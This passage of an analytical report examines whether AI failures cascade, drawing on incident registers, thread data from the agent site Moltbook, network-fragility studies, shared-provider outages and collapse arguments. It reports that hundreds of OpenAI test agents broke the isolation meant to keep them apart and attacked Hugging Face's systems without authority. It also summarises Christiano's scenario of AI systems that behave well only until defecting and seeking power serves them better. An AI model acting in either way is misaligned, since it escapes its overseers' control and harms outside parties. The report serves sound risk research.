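The tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events, as MIT acknowledges. It also has no measure of spread. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, the Georgetown University framework behind the tracker's original ten categories, lists both severity and spread as future features. The tracker now includes severity, but a rating of 4 could describe either one system that did great damage or a fault that passed through fifty systems.

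### Curves fitted to AI errors and incidents

No published study appears to have fitted a power law, with or without a cutoff, to the harm done by AI incidents, though several address part of the question.

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find reports of AI incidents among hundreds of millions of news articles. They built a register by grouping articles about the same event, so an analyst could count the reports on each incident. A curve fitted to those counts would measure publicity, which depends on who the victim was and what else was in the news. The method also requires an article to identify an actor, an AI system, a type of event, and a time or place, so it would tend to miss slow harms that no single article describes as an event.

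*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fits curves to the severity of language models' mistakes, not of incidents. It graded the errors of 21 models and compared several curves for each. The best fit was a stretched exponential (which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but faster than a power law) for 13 models, a truncated power law for four, and an exponential for the other four. A pure power law was best for none. The scale itself imposes a cutoff, because it had only eight levels above zero and no error can score above the highest. The fits therefore don't show that errors have a natural limit. The severity of a wrong answer is also a poor guide to what happens after somebody acts on it.

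The concentration scores of Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the five severity levels, so they do not measure the tail. Environmental and infrastructure harm scored highest, and the paper suggests that such categories may deserve closer examination. By the index's formula, a category with every incident at the same level would score 0.462, and environmental harm scored 0.461. Nearly all of its incidents therefore sit at one level, and the paper's separate analysis of the ratings shows that this level is low. The high score reflects how few serious environmental incidents the register contains, and Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher score does not mean greater severity.

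Records of self-driving car incidents are among the more uniform, since they all involve the same kind of machine. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated 96% of these incidents from 2014 to 2025 as negligible or minor, and only three as "substantial". Weighted by severity, the incidents showed a rising trend that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078). The researchers chose the weights themselves and gave each substantial incident a weight of 10, so the trend may depend heavily on when those three happened. Three events in the upper range are far too few to locate a cutoff.

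### Thread sizes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site whose members are AI agents, provides much better data on size, though it records conversations instead of failures. It opened in January 2026. People configure the agents, which then post, comment and vote through an automated interface. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents up to 6 October 2026.

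That population is several hundred times larger than the largest laboratory group, but its size depends on what is counted. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only about 12% ever posted or commented. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled all the registered accounts, an average of 88 each. All the agents in the data run on one software framework, OpenClaw, so a flaw in it could affect them all at once.

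The number of comments per post on Moltbook has a heavy tail. Among posts with at least 100 comments, a pure power law gives a density exponent of 2.22, the same exponent that Venkatesh and Cui found for cascades of work in their laboratory groups. But the two studies counted different things, and a log-normal, or equivalently a power law with a cutoff, fits the Moltbook data better. A pure power law was adequate for the launch phase alone.

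This could be a sign of a finite-size cutoff. The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch and later fell by more than a factor of ten, and a smaller population should have a lower cutoff. But the full record also contains far more posts than the launch phase, and a bend can be visible in a large sample but not in a small one. Data collection also became less complete from June onward. Fitting a curve to each month separately, with the same number of posts in each, would show whether the cutoff fell with the population.

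The shape of the discussions is more informative about spread. If each comment prompted one further comment on average, as at the critical point, the depth of a discussion (its longest chain of replies) would grow as the square root of the number of comments. A discussion with 100 comments would then be twice as deep as one with 25. De Marzo and colleagues found that depth grew only as the 0.1 power, which would make the larger discussion about 15% deeper. The median depth was three, and discussions grew large mainly because many agents replied directly to the original post.

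A post with 90 comments is therefore mostly one message that reached 90 readers, much like a common-cause failure. The depth analysis covers only discussions with fewer than 100 comments, so it leaves out half a percent of posts but about 62% of all comments. Agents can also influence one another by voting. The site can rank posts by votes, so an agent's vote can make a post more visible to others, and this influence does not appear in reply chains.

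Most posts stopped receiving comments within a few hours. The rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as earlier research had found for human Twitter users. Typical discussions therefore ended because attention moved elsewhere, long before they ran out of agents, which resembles damping. Spam makes the few very large discussions harder to interpret. De Marzo and colleagues removed posts that automated accounts had flooded, which made up 0.8% of all posts but held about half of all stored comments.

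### Removing the hubs

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) maps who commented on whose posts among 39,924 Moltbook agents. The median agent received comments from six others, and the most popular one from 1,031. A densely connected core of 343 agents, 0.9% of the total, held much of the network together.

Sodano and colleagues then deleted agents from the map and measured the largest group that remained connected. They deleted agents at random, or started with those that had received comments from the most agents, or started with those that had commented on the most agents' posts.

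| Agents deleted | Largest group possible | Random deletion | Most commented-on first | Most active commenters first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 95% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 80% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Random deletion did almost no damage beyond the loss of the deleted agents, but deleting the most active 1% of commenters, about 400 agents, cut off nearly a quarter of the network. Sodano and colleagues call this fragility. It is a problem for anyone who relies on the network, but it could also help contain a false claim, because a moderator could split the network by suspending a few hundred accounts.

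Some of those accounts may have been spam. One agent had written 120,969 comments by the time of the study, or more than 2,000 a day even if it started on the day the site opened. If such accounts provided many of the links, the network of agents that read and answer one another is sparser and less dependent on hubs than the mapped network.

The map also overstates how far a claim could travel. If the direction of comments does not matter, 99.9% of agents belong to one connected group, and the paper concludes that information can spread through the whole system. When direction counts, the largest group in which every agent can reach every other contains only 33.5% of agents. Claims can still pass into and out of that group, so the true reach from a given agent probably lies between those figures.

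De Marzo and colleagues go further and warn that the network has no epidemic threshold, so misinformation could persist indefinitely and reach everyone through the hubs. Their warning follows from a well-known result about epidemics on networks whose links follow a power law. That result applies to infinitely large networks, though, and Sodano and colleagues found that a pure power law did not fully describe Moltbook's links. It also assumes that every contact has the same chance of passing the claim on, but an agent with a thousand contacts may ignore most of what it receives. Neither study tracked a false claim from one agent to the next.

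### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In one recorded event, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

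The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. The test had a fixed pool of agents, which limited how many could join the attack, and more than half of them did.

If every participant had joined because another agent recruited it, the theory section's equation for the share of a system that a cascade takes would give a branching ratio of about 1.5. At that ratio, a pool ten times as large would have had about 7,000 participants. But the agents were working on the same test and could read the same messages, so many may have reached the same idea independently or responded to one widely read message. Those agents would have joined anyway, so the true ratio would be lower. Distinguishing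 these explanations would require repeating the test with the messages blocked and counting how many agents still attacked.

The incident also shows that a link between organisations can exist without anyone having planned it. OpenAI's agents had no business with Hugging Face and no authority to act there, so an inventory of approved connections between companies would not have included this one.

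### Adoption, authority and shared providers

Approved connections are easier to count and are becoming more common. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question each time. Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Neither figure shows whether a firm's agents deal with anyone outside it.

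Finance has the best data on what AI systems may do without a person's approval. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that AI made at least some decisions automatically in 55% of its uses, but all of them in only 2%. The 2% figure is probably higher now, because the survey predates the recent spread of agents. The survey also counts decisions inside a firm. Estimating cascades between sectors requires the number of agents that can pay, place orders or change records at another organisation, which nobody seems to publish.

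The same survey measured how much firms rely on the same suppliers. The three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers and 44% of the model providers that firms named. A third of all uses of AI came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years before. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring and lacked data. The British figures may therefore be among the best available, even though they are two years old and cover one sector.

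Separate customers' services have already failed together because they relied on the same AI provider. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. OpenAI attributed the outage to a new monitoring tool that overloaded the systems controlling its servers. A staged release limits a failure only if each stage lasts long enough for problems to appear. In this case, the tool had caused no trouble on a test cluster, and stored network addresses kept the servers working for long enough that the fault became visible only after the rollout was well under way.

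AI providers also depend on other suppliers. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 made ChatGPT unreachable for many users even though OpenAI's models were working. A company that uses two AI providers as a precaution gains little protection if both depend on the same network or cloud service.

### More users or more spread

Most of this evidence concerns the number of users. When more firms use AI, and more of them use the same provider, more firms can fail at once, but this doesn't by itself raise the branching ratio.

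The number of recorded incidents has also grown. MIT finds that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that somebody caused on purpose. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. Most of the deliberate incidents involve people using AI against other people, so a doubling would suggest more criminals with better tools, or more reporting. It would not show that failures in one AI system cause failures in others more often than before.

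There is little evidence of spread among deployed agents beyond the Hugging Face incident and Moltbook, where reply chains stay short. A register that consistently recorded the size and cause of incidents could provide much better evidence. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires part of this from financial firms. According to Gomez and colleagues, its thresholds include the number of clients affected, the duration, the cost and the number of member states involved, and firms must combine incidents that share a root cause. Size is therefore measured in fixed units, and failures with the same cause are not counted as separate events.

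A register of AI incidents would also need to record which earlier failure, if any, caused each new one. An analyst could then estimate the branching ratio directly, which takes far less data than finding a cutoff. If the true ratio is 0.9 and the number of new failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, tracing 360 failures would give the ratio to within about 0.1.

The sample has to include failures that caused no others, but firms are least likely to report those. If each failure causes 0.9 others on average, about 41% cause none. If half of those went unrecorded, the recorded failures would average about 1.13, and a system whose cascades die out would appear to be above the critical point.

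## Arguments about cascades of civilization scale

No recorded AI or infrastructure failure has come close to killing a tenth of humanity, so we cannot tell from past failures whether linked AI systems could cause one that deadly. The argument that they could relies on extrapolating from other disasters and reasoning about what happens to a society when the systems it depends on stop working.

### Early versions of the argument

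The economist Robin Hanson made part of the case, without mentioning AI, in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), a draft book chapter. He collected published power-law exponents for deaths in disasters, which were about 1.4 for floods, tornadoes and terrorist attacks, 0.41 for wars and earthquakes, and 0.26 for outbreaks of measles and whooping cough. When the exponent is below 1, the largest events account for most of the expected deaths. At 0.41, each doubling in event size adds about 1.5 times as many expected deaths as the doubling before it. Hanson concludes that anyone who worries about wars at all should worry most about one that kills a large share of humanity.

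Since no disaster can kill more people than exist, Hanson tried two ways of ending the power law. Let *S* be the number of deaths the power law alone would give, *T* the world's population, and *D* the actual deaths. With a hard cutoff, *D* equals *S* until everyone is dead. With a soft one,

1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

which means that a disaster with *S* equal to *T* kills only half of humanity. The soft cutoff allows for differences between people in location, health and wealth. With a power law like the one for wars, the hard cutoff gives about one chance in a thousand each year that everyone dies, and the soft one gives less than one in three million. That difference of more than three thousandfold comes entirely from the choice of formula, in a range with no data.

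The choice of cutoff changes the probability of an event that kills a tenth of humanity by only about 4%, because *S* has to reach *T*/10 with the hard cutoff and *T*/9 with the soft one. Either way, the probability is roughly one in 400 a year if the power law holds that far. Hanson warns that these exponents are known to apply only within the range of sizes in the data.

Hanson's explanation of why large disasters do so much damage applies to AI more easily than his numbers do. A modern economy depends on constant supplies from specialised systems such as electricity, water, food and transport, and he argues that a long failure of any one of them can bring down the rest. Cooperation also weakens in a crisis. People usually behave well because they expect to deal with one another again, but a judge who would normally refuse a bribe may accept one when his life is at stake.

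*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies similar reasoning to automation. It describes a society that has automated so much work that it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack exposes some of these systems to conditions unlike those they were trained for, and they fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance and expose more systems to unfamiliar conditions. Christiano adds that some systems may have learned to seek influence and behave well only while that serves this aim. Once a catastrophe would serve it better, many could stop cooperating at about the same time. His scenario is therefore partly a cascade and partly a common-cause failure.

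One commenter on the post objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would police one another. Another replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without much coordination. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that, in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, made the argument about technology in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that humanity might one day invent a single technology that destroys civilization by default. Manheim argues that many harmless or useful technologies could together have the same effect, because each new one depends on others. If a system needs all of its *N* components, and each fails independently with probability *F*, the whole system fails with probability

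1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*

If a system has 100 components that each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 9.5%. If every component has an independent backup with the same failure rate, the chance that some component and its backup both fail is about 0.01%. But if the failures come from software faults that the backups share, the chance is still 9.5%.

Manheim gives three conditions for a collapse. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems. Serious failures must be rare enough that the systems become too complex to maintain or replace before the first one happens. Failures must also either spread from system to system or come from a shared point of failure. He says the risk is probably not yet critical, and he accepts that a trend towards robust technology, or better ways of finding weak points, would refute his hypothesis.

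### Recent versions

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a sudden catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI from an accumulative one. In the accumulative version, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and loss of trust in institutions gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes an unrecoverable collapse.

In the model of interdependent networks by Buldyrev and colleagues, losing about 39% of nodes causes a total collapse when nodes have four links on average. If gradual damage reduces the average to three links, the loss needed falls to about 18%, and at 2.6 links it is less than 6%. The number of nodes stays the same as links are lost, so a society could become more vulnerable to a total collapse without connecting any more systems.

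Hammond and colleagues (2025) catalogue the risks of many AI agents acting together and the conditions that produce them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* generalizes many of these risks and focuses on their effects on society. In one of its scenarios, trading agents in an electricity market copy one another, collude without explicit agreement or develop their own ways of communicating. In another, interactions between agents in a welfare system effectively give each person a social score. Such harms can arise even when every agent does its own task well. The scenarios are constructed from existing research, so they show how a failure might arise but don't measure how far it would go.

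### From a fault to a lasting collapse

The strongest form of the argument has four steps: a failure reaches several sectors, several essential functions stop at once, they stay stopped for longer than stockpiles and manual work can cover, and restarting them requires the systems that have failed.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its four steps, each given the steps before it. If each chance were one in ten, the chain's probability would be one in 10,000. Doubling all four would make the chain sixteen times as likely, or one in 625. These numbers are illustrative, but automation could plausibly raise all four chances at once, because a firm that hands more work to AI agents also tends to lose the staff who could do that work by hand.

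Reaching several sectors is probably the easiest step, since a fault in something they share is enough, even if no failure spreads from one sector to another. Manheim gives the example of metallic car paint. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their different paint suppliers all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Research on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers relied on the same supplier further up the supply chain.

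One objection is that sectors keep separate controls. The blackouts in India and Spain stopped at boundaries between grids, and Amazon's 2025 outage stayed in one region. This is a good reason to doubt that failures will spread through links, but a weaker reason to doubt common-cause failures. Engineers design boundaries for the faults they expect, and a shared fault can already be on both sides. Manheim cites Spectre, a set of security flaws that affected every processor that saved time by guessing which instructions would come next.

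The next step, from failed agents to stopped functions, is harder. A hospital can lose its diagnostic agent and still treat patients. In the 2024 survey of British finance, AI made all the decisions automatically in only 2% of its uses. To cause 800 million deaths, the stoppage would also have to cover much of the world. The Indian blackout of 31 July 2012 affected about 600 million people, and a disaster confined to India would have to kill more than half of its 1.4 billion people to reach that toll.

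### The same failure for six hours and for six weeks

If 30% of the components behind a country's water, food and medicine supplies fail at once, the cascade has the same size whether they are back after six hours or six weeks. The table assumes that stocks cover one day of normal water use, ten days of food and thirty days of medicine. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Supply | Assumed stock | Six hours, supply stops completely | Six weeks, supply falls by 30% | Six weeks, supply stops completely |
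| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water | 1 day | No shortage | 39 days at 70% of normal | 41 days with none |
| Food | 10 days | No shortage | 9 days at 70% of normal | 32 days with none |
| Medicine | 30 days | No shortage | No shortage | 12 days with none |

In the fourth column, stocks have to replace only the missing 30%, so a ten-day stock of food lasts 33 days. Rationing could prevent most deaths in that case. In the last column, people would have to find other water within days or die.

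The long outage lasts 168 times as long as the short one, but the harm grows by far more than that, because the short outage causes no shortage even if every supply stops. This holds as long as stocks last longer than six hours and some run out within six weeks. The last two columns have the same number of failed components and the same duration, but losing 30% of the components reduces the supply by 30% in the fourth column and stops it altogether in the fifth, as it would in an interdependent network that had crossed its threshold. If crews can keep 70% of the water flowing by hand, the country is in the fourth column instead of the fifth.

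The large outages described earlier are closer to the six-hour case. Most ended within a day, and even the CrowdStrike failure was almost over after ten days. None of them tested whether a society could keep its essential functions going for six weeks.

### Repair and disconnection

Probably the best objection to the argument is that people can respond to a failure by disconnecting the faulty system, reloading an older version of the software or doing the work themselves. After the CrowdStrike failure, technicians repaired many of the machines by hand.

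Disconnecting a system helps only if the organisation can work without it. Manheim describes a dairy farm that has moved its records to an online service. If the service stops, the farm may not know what supplies it has or what it usually orders, and may be unable to feed its cows. Old equipment and skills disappear once nobody needs them, and older software may not run on new machines. According to a conference slide in USENIX's *ACME*, automation takes over computer operators' easy tasks and leaves them the unfamiliar ones, without the practice that would prepare them. Christiano says in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that a world with many fast, specialised AI systems could become hard for people to understand, which would make it harder to repair.

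Manheim also argues that moderate investment in reliability can make matters worse. It prevents the small failures that would reveal weak points, so the system has grown larger and more complex by the time a serious failure comes. Firms have little reason to invest more, because a firm cannot lose more than its own value, however much damage its failure does to others. Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) makes a similar point about AI developers, who do not bear the cost of diffuse harm to society.

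This shows that recovery could fail, but not that it will. Manheim himself gives computer networks as a counterexample, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. An organisation can also practise working without its agents for a day or a week, which would preserve skills and reveal hidden dependencies. The argument is strongest for functions that nobody has run by hand for years, even in rehearsal.

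Whether a collapse counts as lasting also depends on the timescale. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* argues that extinction would be fairly unlikely even after a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people and left 800,000 alive. Hanson estimates that about a hundred survivors living close together could be enough for humanity to regain its present population and productivity within 20,000 years. Some writers would call that a recovery, but the collapse would be permanent for anyone alive when it happened. A civilization-scale event can therefore have almost no chance of causing extinction.

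### From component counts to deaths

Another objection is that the number of failed components does not measure harm. Sah, of Harrisburg University of Science and Technology, separates the two by writing expected loss as

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, automation) × average severity of harm

The middle term is the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation. When a person checks every output, many failures cause no harm, so this chance is lower than when the system acts by itself.

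The number of people affected does not measure harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and recovery is still possible. About one in eleven people use ChatGPT weekly, so an hour's outage would come close to the 10% threshold. Grey and Segerie clearly mean something much worse, since their examples include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza.

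The objection also applies in the other direction, because harm can grow faster than the number of failed components. In the figures that Hanson collected, earthquake energy has an exponent of about 1 and earthquake deaths have an exponent of 0.41. If deaths depended only on energy, an earthquake with twice the energy would kill more than five times as many people. Hanson says only that the difference may reflect social collapse after large disasters, but part of it probably comes from where earthquakes strike. If the number of failed AI components had an exponent of 1.2 and harm grew with its square, harm would have an exponent of 0.6. The rare largest cascades would then cause most of the expected harm, even though most failed components would be in smaller cascades.

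The AI Incident Database's entry on Tesla's Autopilot covers more than a dozen fatal accidents, so extrapolating from known AI failures to 800 million deaths also means extrapolating by a factor of about 67 million. If deaths follow a power law with an exponent of 1, an event that kills 800 million is 67 million times rarer than one that kills a dozen. With Hanson's exponent for wars, it is only about 1,600 times rarer. Nobody has measured the exponent for deaths from AI failures or shown that a power law holds over that range. Even the cap estimated from hundreds of data breaches turned out to be far too low.

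Christiano, Manheim and Kasirzadeh argue from mechanisms, so they don't need the extrapolation. Their case depends instead on the steps from a fault to a lasting collapse, and there is little evidence for the later steps.

### A jump that small incidents do not foreshadow

Small incidents would give little warning of a catastrophe if harm jumps once a system crosses a threshold. Perrier (2025) models such a jump in a short theoretical preprint, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. A quantity α, such as the computing power behind a system or the strength of attacks on it, fluctuates at random. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss while α is below a critical value α_c. When α rises above α_c, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant state with a large loss.

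In the simplest version, every crossing causes a loss of at least *y*₀, so no loss falls between zero and *y*₀. For any loss *y* in that gap,

P(loss > *y*) = P(α ≥ α_c)

The chance of a large loss is then the chance of crossing the threshold. If that chance is one in 200 a year, a 20-year record will contain no crossing nine times out of ten. An analyst could fit a curve to hundreds of small losses from other causes and learn nothing about the large one. Perrier therefore recommends finding and monitoring the quantity that drives the crossing.

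The preprint contains no data and doesn't identify α for any real system. Its worked example also doesn't produce the jump, because the size of the new state grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. A system that had only just crossed would suffer a small loss and appear in the record as a small incident.

The interdependent networks of Buldyrev and colleagues are a better illustration. With four links per node, 71% of the nodes still work after an initial loss of 20%, 46% after a loss of 35%, and none after a loss of 39%. Someone who had seen only the smaller losses would notice the growing damage but have little reason to expect that a slightly larger loss would cause total collapse.

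In a branching process, by contrast, small incidents give a warning, because the average cascade grows as the branching ratio approaches 1. A register of AI incidents could therefore show a system approaching the critical point if failures spread one by one, but it might miss an approaching collapse if the systems depended on one another for their basic functions.

### Harm that does not come from spreading failures

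Cascade statistics don't measure harm from AI systems that work as somebody intended, such as a system that helps an attacker choose targets. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists properties that AI shares with past causes of mass death. An AI system can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and it may coordinate with other systems or seek power.

An engineered pandemic is a cascade that spreads through people, so its size can't exceed the number of people who could catch the disease. Linking AI systems doesn't raise that limit, but AI could make such a pandemic more likely by helping someone design the pathogen. Measuring the branching ratio of failures among trading agents wouldn't help estimate that risk.

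Slow harm can also build up without any failure. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes environmental damage that arises as AI becomes part of industries and infrastructure. One mechanism is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes an activity cheaper and people do more of it. Another is path dependence, in which earlier investments make it hard to change course. If AI made oil extraction cheaper and companies extracted more, the extra emissions could do lasting damage while every component worked as designed, so a register of failures would not include that damage, however large.
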